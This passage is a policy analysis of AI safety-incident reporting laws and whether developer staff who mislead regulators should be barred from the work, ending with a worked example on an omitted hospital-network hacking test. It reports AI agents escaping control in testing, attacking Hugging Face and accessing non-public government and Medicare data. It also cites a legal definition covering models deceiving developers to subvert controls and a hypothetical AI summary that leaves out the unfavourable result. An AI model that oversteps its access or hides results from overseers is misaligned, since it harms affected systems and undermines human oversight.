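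OpenAI had told the attorney general's office that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta then used the figure against the company, calling the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents". He could hardly have ignored it, but lawyers at other developers will have noticed that OpenAI supplied one of the most quotable lines in the case against it by carefully counting and reporting its failures.

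### Incidents that come late or never need reporting

It isn't clear that SB 53 would have required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack. Three of the law's four kinds of critical safety incident involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to subvert the developer's controls, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Such deception does not count if it happens in an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". The agents that attacked Hugging Face were in a test, and lawyers could argue about which behaviour the test was meant to elicit. According to the Assembly's analysis, legislators had narrowed some kinds of incident to those that actually cause harm.

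A developer can therefore stay silent about a serious break-in without missing a deadline or making a misleading statement. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, Scott Singer and others, 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment, describes SB 53 as a way to collect evidence about AI risks for future policy, and argues that California will need to make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

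Late reporting is a separate problem from dishonest reporting. According to California's complaint, OpenAI models accessed non-public data from Australian government websites in June 2026. OpenAI was late in notifying Australia that its agents had accessed a portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The delay alone doesn't suggest that anyone meant to deceive the Australian government, because a company that runs thousands of agents may learn what one of them did only after searching its logs, and may then need time to identify the system's owner.

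California's 15-day reporting period runs from "discovering" an incident, which gives a company some reason to put off reaching a conclusion. In New York and Illinois, the 72-hour period can start when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has happened, so putting off final confirmation doesn't extend the deadline. Neither approach sets a date by which a company must investigate whether an incident has happened.

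### Proposals in Congress and the White House accord

The federal proposal most relevant to misreporting is the draft Great American AI Act. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* finds that the draft's rules for frontier models closely track the three state laws. According to a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI, section 111 would require transparency and incident reporting, and section 112 would let CAISI set up a system of independent auditors. CAISI would administer both sections and receive $100 million a year.

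A law requiring developers to send safety reports to a federal agency could make employees criminally liable without mentioning them, because a knowing lie in a report would fall under section 1001. The state laws could have the same effect on a smaller scale, because each lets a developer meet its incident-reporting duty by following an equivalent federal rule that the state has designated. An employee who lied in a report sent to a federal agency under such a rule would risk prosecution, whereas the same lie to a state office might lead only to a civil penalty for the company.

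Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy's AI Agent Accountability Act addresses harm caused by AI agents. According to the trade news site MeriTalk, anyone who knowingly runs an AI agent that recklessly causes hacking damage would be liable under the existing computer crime law. Developers would face criminal and civil liability if they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack and failed to build in reasonable safeguards. Murphy said that the heads of big AI companies would have to "develop responsibly or face prison time".

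The bill would not punish an executive for lying to a regulator about an agent's abilities, and it might discourage honest reports, because a test result showing that a model can hack would also be evidence that the developer knew it could. The words "had reason to know" reduce the incentive to avoid such tests, since a company that chose not to run them could still be liable. They do less to encourage a company that has run the tests to disclose the results.

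The accord that AI companies signed at the White House in September 2026 is voluntary, so breaking it carries no penalty of its own. But if a company falsely claims in public to be keeping a promise about how it manages catastrophic risk, the claim could be a misleading statement under the state laws.

These bills are still pending after the November elections, but any that have not passed when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. President Trump has repeatedly rejected new AI regulation, and the federal government has also opposed the states' attempts to regulate frontier AI, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes. Unless Congress or a court intervenes, the New York and Illinois laws will take effect two days before the new Congress meets.

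## Should AI developer staff face such bars?

A nuclear engineer who lies to the NRC can be barred from nuclear work, whereas an AI evaluator who lies in a state safety report mostly exposes the employer to financial loss. Several politicians want to change who bears the risk, but their proposals mainly concern what AI systems do rather than what people report. Senator Bernie Sanders, for instance, has proposed a 20-year prison term for anyone who develops superintelligence, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*.

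In an opinion article, *No one is personally accountable for AI. This must change*, Giorgos Tsetis (2026) called for personal consequences for AI leaders who knowingly release dangerous systems or hide problems from regulators. He left open whether the penalties should be civil or criminal. Tsetis cofounded a company that sells hair-growth supplements and now invests in AI companies, including Anthropic and xAI.

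The argument for barring AI staff who mislead a regulator has four premises:

1. Regulators depend on developers' own tests.
2. The fines that companies face are small beside the stakes.
3. Individuals control what a safety report includes.
4. A credible personal sanction would make those individuals report more truthfully.

### How well the premises hold up

Regulators do depend on developers, at least for now. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) argues that checking safety claims falls largely to developers or evaluators they hire. *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (Slabe, 2026) recounts that after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Anthropic searched the records of its own tests and found three intrusions nobody had noticed. No regulator could have made that search without the records. OpenAI did not report an incident in May involving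 RubyGems, a library of software packages, according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. LawAI thinks uncertainty about the EU's reporting duty may partly explain this. Anthropic, however, disclosed its intrusions without any threat of a personal ban.

Outside checks could reduce that dependence. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a July bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would make the largest developers open their records, staff and systems to licensed outside verifiers. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a blueprint for federal law from the policy group ARI, proposes government examiners modeled on the Federal Reserve teams that supervise the biggest banks. But examiners would still need honest answers, as the OCC's experience at Wells Fargo suggests.

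Even a very large fine doesn't stop the person who lied from writing the next report. This is a better argument for a personal bar than the claim that fines are too small, since Congress could raise them. Tsetis calls corporate penalties "just another line item", which is a fair description of California's $1 million maximum. It fits the FRONTIER Act less well, because the bill has the same maximum but counts each day as a separate violation, so a false report left uncorrected for 90 days could cost $90 million. An article in Lawfare raises the "judgment-proof" problem, that a company cannot pay for a disaster that costs more than it owns. But a fine for a false report only has to exceed what the company expected to gain from it, after allowing for the chance of getting away with it.

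Individuals control what a company reports when they lie, but often not when a report misleads because of internal confusion. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) objects more generally that thousands of people may feed into a company's systems, which makes it hard to find one decision-maker. But that paper is about harm that AI agents cause, and a safety report is much narrower in scope. If somebody deleted a row from a table of results, the document's history may well show who did it. A bar for deliberate lies would not address confusion like that described by the paralegal at Cruise, however. American law also doesn't normally hold officers liable for a company's violations unless they were directly involved, according to Fontenot, Broder and colleagues (2026) in *Corporate Governance 2026*.

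The last premise has the least evidence, since nobody appears to have measured whether the threat of a bar makes people more truthful. Tsetis writes that personal liability made him worry about dangers that weren't on the safety checklist, and meant that problems reached him early. That is one executive's recollection, and it concerns liability for harmful products rather than for false reports.

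A bar might also work by making unethical requests easier to refuse. *The social dilemma in artificial intelligence development* (2021) argued for national registers of AI developers and a code that binds all of them. A developer could then refuse unethical work without much fear of losing the job to someone more compliant, because any replacement would be under the same code. An evaluator whose manager wants a result left out could answer, "I'd lose my right to do this work, and so would the next person you ask." This approach is as untested as deterrence, but it seems more promising because the evaluator doesn't have to estimate the chance of getting caught.

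### Licences for engineers, and the failed software exam

The NRC can bar people from nuclear work because companies need a licence to do that work. Nobody needs a licence to train an AI model, so there is no obvious activity to bar anyone from. One answer is to license the people, as *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019) suggested for developers of high-risk AI, starting with systems such as facial recognition for the police. The licensing of engineers is the natural precedent, but it is discouraging.

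Every US state licenses professional engineers, but most engineers in industry don't need a licence. According to *NSPE Makes Progress in Campaign Against Exemptions* (Golden, 2017), states had passed the original licensing laws by 1950, and some people see an exemption for industry as a concession needed to pass them. William Bracken, writing for Florida's engineering board, describes a campaign around 1940 in which industrial firms and utilities argued that the public needed no further protection as long as a firm took responsibility for its engineers' work and was liable for their negligence.

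California's exemption is broad. Under the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 6747*, most of the state's licensing rules do not apply to engineering work that a manufacturing, research or other industrial corporation does on its own products. The exemption covers employees, temporary staff and contractors, but not civil engineering. Even if testing an AI model counted as engineering, a developer's staff in California would almost certainly be exempt.

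NSPE's *Professional Licensing Exemptions* counts 53 states and territories with some kind of exemption. NSPE, a society of professional engineers, wants to phase out the industrial ones. ASME (2014), the mechanical engineers' society, opposed this, arguing that engineers would need licences from several states, at some cost and with no benefit to public safety. The firms' argument from 1940 is reasonable if the aim is to compensate victims, but much weaker if the aim is an honest report, because a company that profits from a misleading letter can't be relied on to discipline whoever wrote it.

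Software engineers had even less reason to get a licence. Texas began licensing them in 1998, though the Association for Computing Machinery objected that the idea was "premature", according to *Prioritizing Policies for Furthering Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the United States* (2022). A national exam followed in 2013, which NSPE had developed with the Texas board and two bodies representing electrical and computer engineers, according to NSPE's *NCEES Ends Software Engineering PE Exam* (2018). Only 81 people took it in its first five years, and 19 registered for the 2018 sitting. NCEES, the council that runs the engineering exams, dropped it after April 2019.

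One obstacle, according to IEEE-USA InSight, was that candidates first had to pass a general engineering exam for which many software engineers had no training. The more basic problem was surely that people could do the job without the licence, so the exam's failure is good evidence against a voluntary licence for AI evaluators but poor evidence against a compulsory one.

Regulators can also require a licensed professional's signature for a single task. After the Deepwater Horizon blowout of 2010, the US offshore safety regulator began requiring a professional engineer to certify certain changes to the casing and cement of wells, according to Golden. An AI law could likewise let anyone build and test models but require a registered person to sign the safety report.

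Legislators could also attach the bar to the company instead of creating personal licences. The FRONTIER Act would forbid a large developer from developing or running a frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file. Congress could add a condition that the company must not give certain jobs to a barred person. This fits the argument in a Carnegie Endowment (2025) paper for regulating the developer as a whole rather than particular models. The lack of a licensed activity is therefore a drafting problem, and probably the easiest objection to meet.

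### Seven tests, forty authors

Weld inspectors broadly agree on what an inspection is, but AI evaluators have no such agreement about testing for dangerous capabilities, so they can dispute whether a missing result was material. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a review of OpenAI's plan for federal regulation, found that somebody still has to build the measurement methods, thresholds and institutions to assess these capabilities. An evaluator who drops a result may sincerely think the test was worthless, and the company could find respectable experts to agree.

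Legislators can avoid much of this dispute by requiring developers to report every test. The FRONTIER Act would require a developer to publish the results of every assessment of catastrophic risk it carries out under its framework. If a company ran seven tests and reported six, it would have broken that rule whatever anyone thought of the seventh. The company might call the omitted test "exploratory" and claim that it didn't count, but it could hardly do so if it had to register its tests before running them. A rule on bars should not cover disagreements about what a reported result means.

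Forty people may contribute to a report, and AI models may write parts of it. Chris Painter, president of the evaluation organisation METR, told a Senate hearing in September that AI agents now do so much, so quickly, that people often cannot supervise them in detail. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports that he also said companies rely on AI systems to monitor other AI systems. A warning could pass through several automated summaries before any person sees it. A named signatory would at least have to find out how the company compiled the report, but a bar that applies only to people who knew the report was misleading would catch very few people in such a company.

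The risk that staff will stop writing down their concerns is more serious. Prasoon Goyal's memo about the Davis-Besse nozzles later became evidence against both him and David Geisen, and an AI evaluator who heard that story might prefer to mention a worrying result only in conversation. Kierans and colleagues cite research on Japan's nuclear industry before the Fukushima disaster, which described "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge behind formal compliance. In AI, a computer normally logs the test and its score, so the central fact is recorded even if nobody writes a memo. ARI's proposal to penalise developers that fail to keep required records would help to preserve those logs. But the logs don't contain an evaluator's hunch that the test was too easy, and a harsh rule could easily discourage evaluators from writing it down.

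Frontier developers compete for a small pool of specialists, some of whom could move abroad. A broad bar might also deter honest people from evaluation work, as the nuclear industry's trade association warned in 2014. But going by the NRC's record, a regulator would bar only a handful of people a year. The shortage of specialists makes a formal bar more useful, because a company that badly needs a researcher may overlook an old lie, much as financial firms rehired advisers with records of misconduct. A narrow bar that let people continue technical research would give them little reason to emigrate.

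The experience at Davis-Besse and Boeing suggests that junior and middle-ranking staff would take most of the blame. *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* makes the related criticism that talk of professional ethics can steer attention towards unethical individuals and away from the organisations that constrain them. Slabe would instead punish the company, through a crime of failing to prevent serious harm by an AI system. A company could avoid conviction by proving that it took reasonable precautions. This puts the burden of proof on the party that holds the evidence, and prosecutors would not have to show what any one manager knew. But the crime requires harm, so it would not cover a false report that the regulator caught in time.

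American courts have also convicted senior officers over their employees' violations. Slabe points to *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943) and *United States v. Park* (1975), in which the Supreme Court upheld such convictions. The officers need not have known about the violations, but could defend themselves by showing that they were powerless to prevent them. Convicting an AI executive on that basis would be harsh, but barring the executive from signing safety reports would be easier to justify.

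Finally, the regulator might abuse the power. ARI claims that the Trump administration is regularly blocking releases of frontier models on "unspecified criteria". If so, an official could threaten a company's evaluators over an old report to get a concession on something else. President Trump has called the idea that AI will destroy the world a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). An official who agreed with him might judge an alarming safety report to be misleading. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) distrusts a central regulator for practical and political reasons, and proposes that private bodies certify developers that volunteer. That might protect evaluators from officials, but a developer that wanted to avoid scrutiny could stay out. An independent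 tribunal seems a better safeguard.

### A worked example: the missing hospital test

Suppose a developer tests whether its new model can break into computer networks without human help. In each of four tests, the model attacks a copy of a different network 20 times. The developer has promised to add safeguards before release if the model succeeds more than twice in any test. The model succeeds at most twice in three of the tests, but it breaks into the copy of a hospital's network seven times.

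The law requires the company to report the result of every test to a federal regulator. The evaluation lead knows this but leaves out the hospital test and submits a report with only the three good results. An executive, who saw all four results on a slide the week before, approves it. The model ships on time, and each of them gets a $100,000 bonus for meeting the deadline.

Imagine that Congress had copied each of the four existing systems into AI law with as few changes as possible.

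| Rule copied | Evaluation lead | Executive |
|---|---|---|
| US nuclear | Bar, normally for up to five years | Bar, if the regulator can prove that the executive knew the report was incomplete |
| US aviation | Civil penalty, but no certificate to revoke | The same |
| UK finance | Bar, after a tribunal hearing if the lead wants one | Probably a bar; a breach of the conduct rules even if the omission was careless |
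| US banking | Bar, if the omission earned the lead the bonus or had another qualifying effect | The same, with the executive's dishonesty also to prove |

Under the nuclear rule, the lead has almost no defence. The executive could argue, as Geisen did, that seeing a document is different from having it in mind when signing another one. That argument probably fails if the meeting minutes record the executive asking about the hospital test, but it might succeed if they record only attendance.

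Both have broken the aviation rule by knowingly leaving out the result. But copying that rule would achieve little unless Congress also created a certificate for people who sign safety reports.

The UK rules are hardest on the executive, assuming the regulator has approved them as a senior manager for safety reporting. Jes Staley's case shows that approving someone else's misleading text can be enough for a ban. An executive who had forgotten the slide would have a reasonable defence against a charge of recklessness, but would still have to explain why nobody compared the report with the list of tests.

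The banking rule fits AI developers poorly because of its effect test. The bonus may count as a gain if the regulator can show that an honest report would have delayed the release. If the bonus doesn't count, the regulator might have to show a loss to the company, since an AI developer has no depositors. Congress could replace depositors' interests with public safety in the test. But harm to the public is hardest to prove before anyone attacks a real hospital, which is the best time to act against a false report.

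Suppose the lead honestly doubted the hospital test. The scoring program seemed to count an attempt as a success whenever the mock network crashed by itself, and the lead thought the true number was one or two. This doubt might not help under the nuclear rule, because the lead still knew the law required every result. If the law required only "material" results, the lead could argue that a meaningless number wasn't material. Leaving the figure out could still be reckless under the UK test, because someone who thinks a figure is probably wrong also knows it may be right. The banking regulator would struggle to prove that the lead was dishonest.

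An investigator could test the lead's sincerity by asking whether they had checked the same program on the three tests with good results. A person who looks for faults only in the unwelcome result may be fooling themselves, which is different from lying. The lead could have avoided this trouble by reporting seven successes and adding a sentence on why the number might be too high.

In another version of the case, the test is sound, but the executive sends the lead a message saying "Drop the hospital one," and the lead objects in writing and then complies. The message proves what the executive knew, which was the weak point in the nuclear case. The lead is still liable under all four rules, since none of them excuses a person for following orders, though the NRC would take the lead's junior position into account. The written objection is good evidence against the executive. Awkwardly, it also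 proves that the lead knew the omission was wrong, so the lead has left more evidence than if they had obeyed in silence.

In the last version, nobody asks for the hospital test to be left out. The lead gives the four sets of results to an AI model and asks for a summary, and the model omits that test. The lead skims the summary and submits it, and the executive approves it. Both knew about the hospital result, but neither noticed that it was missing. The nuclear and aviation rules would punish neither of them. The UK regulator could still ask why they didn't take a minute to count the results. The banking regulator would need something worse, such as a habit of sending unread summaries after repeated warnings.

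A liar could also use "the model left it out" as an excuse, after asking for five drafts and submitting the one without the hospital test. The company should therefore have to keep the prompts and rejected drafts, which would be important evidence. *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment* (2026) goes further and suggests a credential whose holder would be strictly liable for any AI-produced work they sign. Strict liability might be reasonable for a modest fine, but it would be too harsh for a career ban because it would treat an overlooked omission like a lie.

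### Choices for anyone drafting a rule

The state of mind required for a bar could depend on the person's role. For most staff, actual knowledge is the safer standard, because evaluators routinely work with uncertain results and could reasonably fear a charge of recklessness over any of them. Recklessness is a fairer standard for the person who signs the report, because they have promised to check. It would also cover an executive who signed despite realising that something might be missing.

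A rule that covers only the signatory is simple, but companies would choose someone expendable to sign, and an executive could order an omission without signing anything. Covering everyone involved would frighten dozens of people who each wrote a paragraph. One compromise is to require a senior signatory and also cover anybody who knowingly causes a false or incomplete report. ARI would require each developer to name an officer responsible for its safety framework, who would be an obvious choice to sign. The signatory's certificate could borrow wording from the FRONTIER Act, which would make the outside verifier's lead partner certify that the verifier's report is accurate and omits nothing material. The Act does not list such a promise among the required contents of a developer's own report.

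A bar on all frontier work would end some careers and stop people from doing research that might make models safer. A bar on signing safety reports would be milder but easy to evade, since the barred person could write the draft for a colleague to sign. The bar would also need to cover preparing the reports and dealing with the regulator. That would be a serious penalty for the evaluation lead but would leave other technical work open. The executive could delegate the reports, so a bar for executives would also have to cover managing the people who produce them.

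Who decides on a bar matters most if the regulator is political. Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary would appoint the official in charge of AI security, and letting that official also ban people would be unwise. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic's draft bill would make the Commerce Department take its evidence to a federal judge before halting a model's release. Congress could require the same before a person is barred. If the regulator needs to act at once, for example because a person is still sending it false results, the aviation system's 60-day limit on appeals is a good model. An emergency order should lapse if the tribunal misses the deadline.

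The right length for a bar is partly a guess, because nobody knows how people would respond to different terms. AI changes so fast that an evaluator's skills might be obsolete after five years away, so a bar of one or two years may be as severe as a longer one in nuclear power. A bar for a first offence could expire automatically. Someone who had misled a regulator twice could be required to show why it should trust them again.

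People who speak up need protection from both their employer and the regulator. California and Illinois already forbid developers to retaliate against certain staff who report violations, and ARI wants similar protection in federal law. But that does little for the lead who objected, complied and now fears the regulator. ARI would also protect a developer that corrects its own filing errors in good faith, and would never penalise one for a truthful disclosure alone. Individuals need similar protection. A rule could spare anyone who corrects a report within, say, ten days and before the regulator has relied on it, even if the original omission was deliberate. A few liars would go unpunished, but the regulator would get the hospital result in time to use it.

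The lead also needs somewhere to send the correction if the executive blocks it. The FRONTIER Act would create a confidential channel for reporting critical safety incidents, open to members of the public. A missing test result is not an incident under the bill's definition, so Congress would have to expand the channel to cover it. Congress could also let staff attach a signed dissent to the report, as Geisen's judges did when they disagreed about his ban. An evaluator who thought the hospital test was sound could then say so, and the executive would have to send the dissent to the regulator with the rest of the report.
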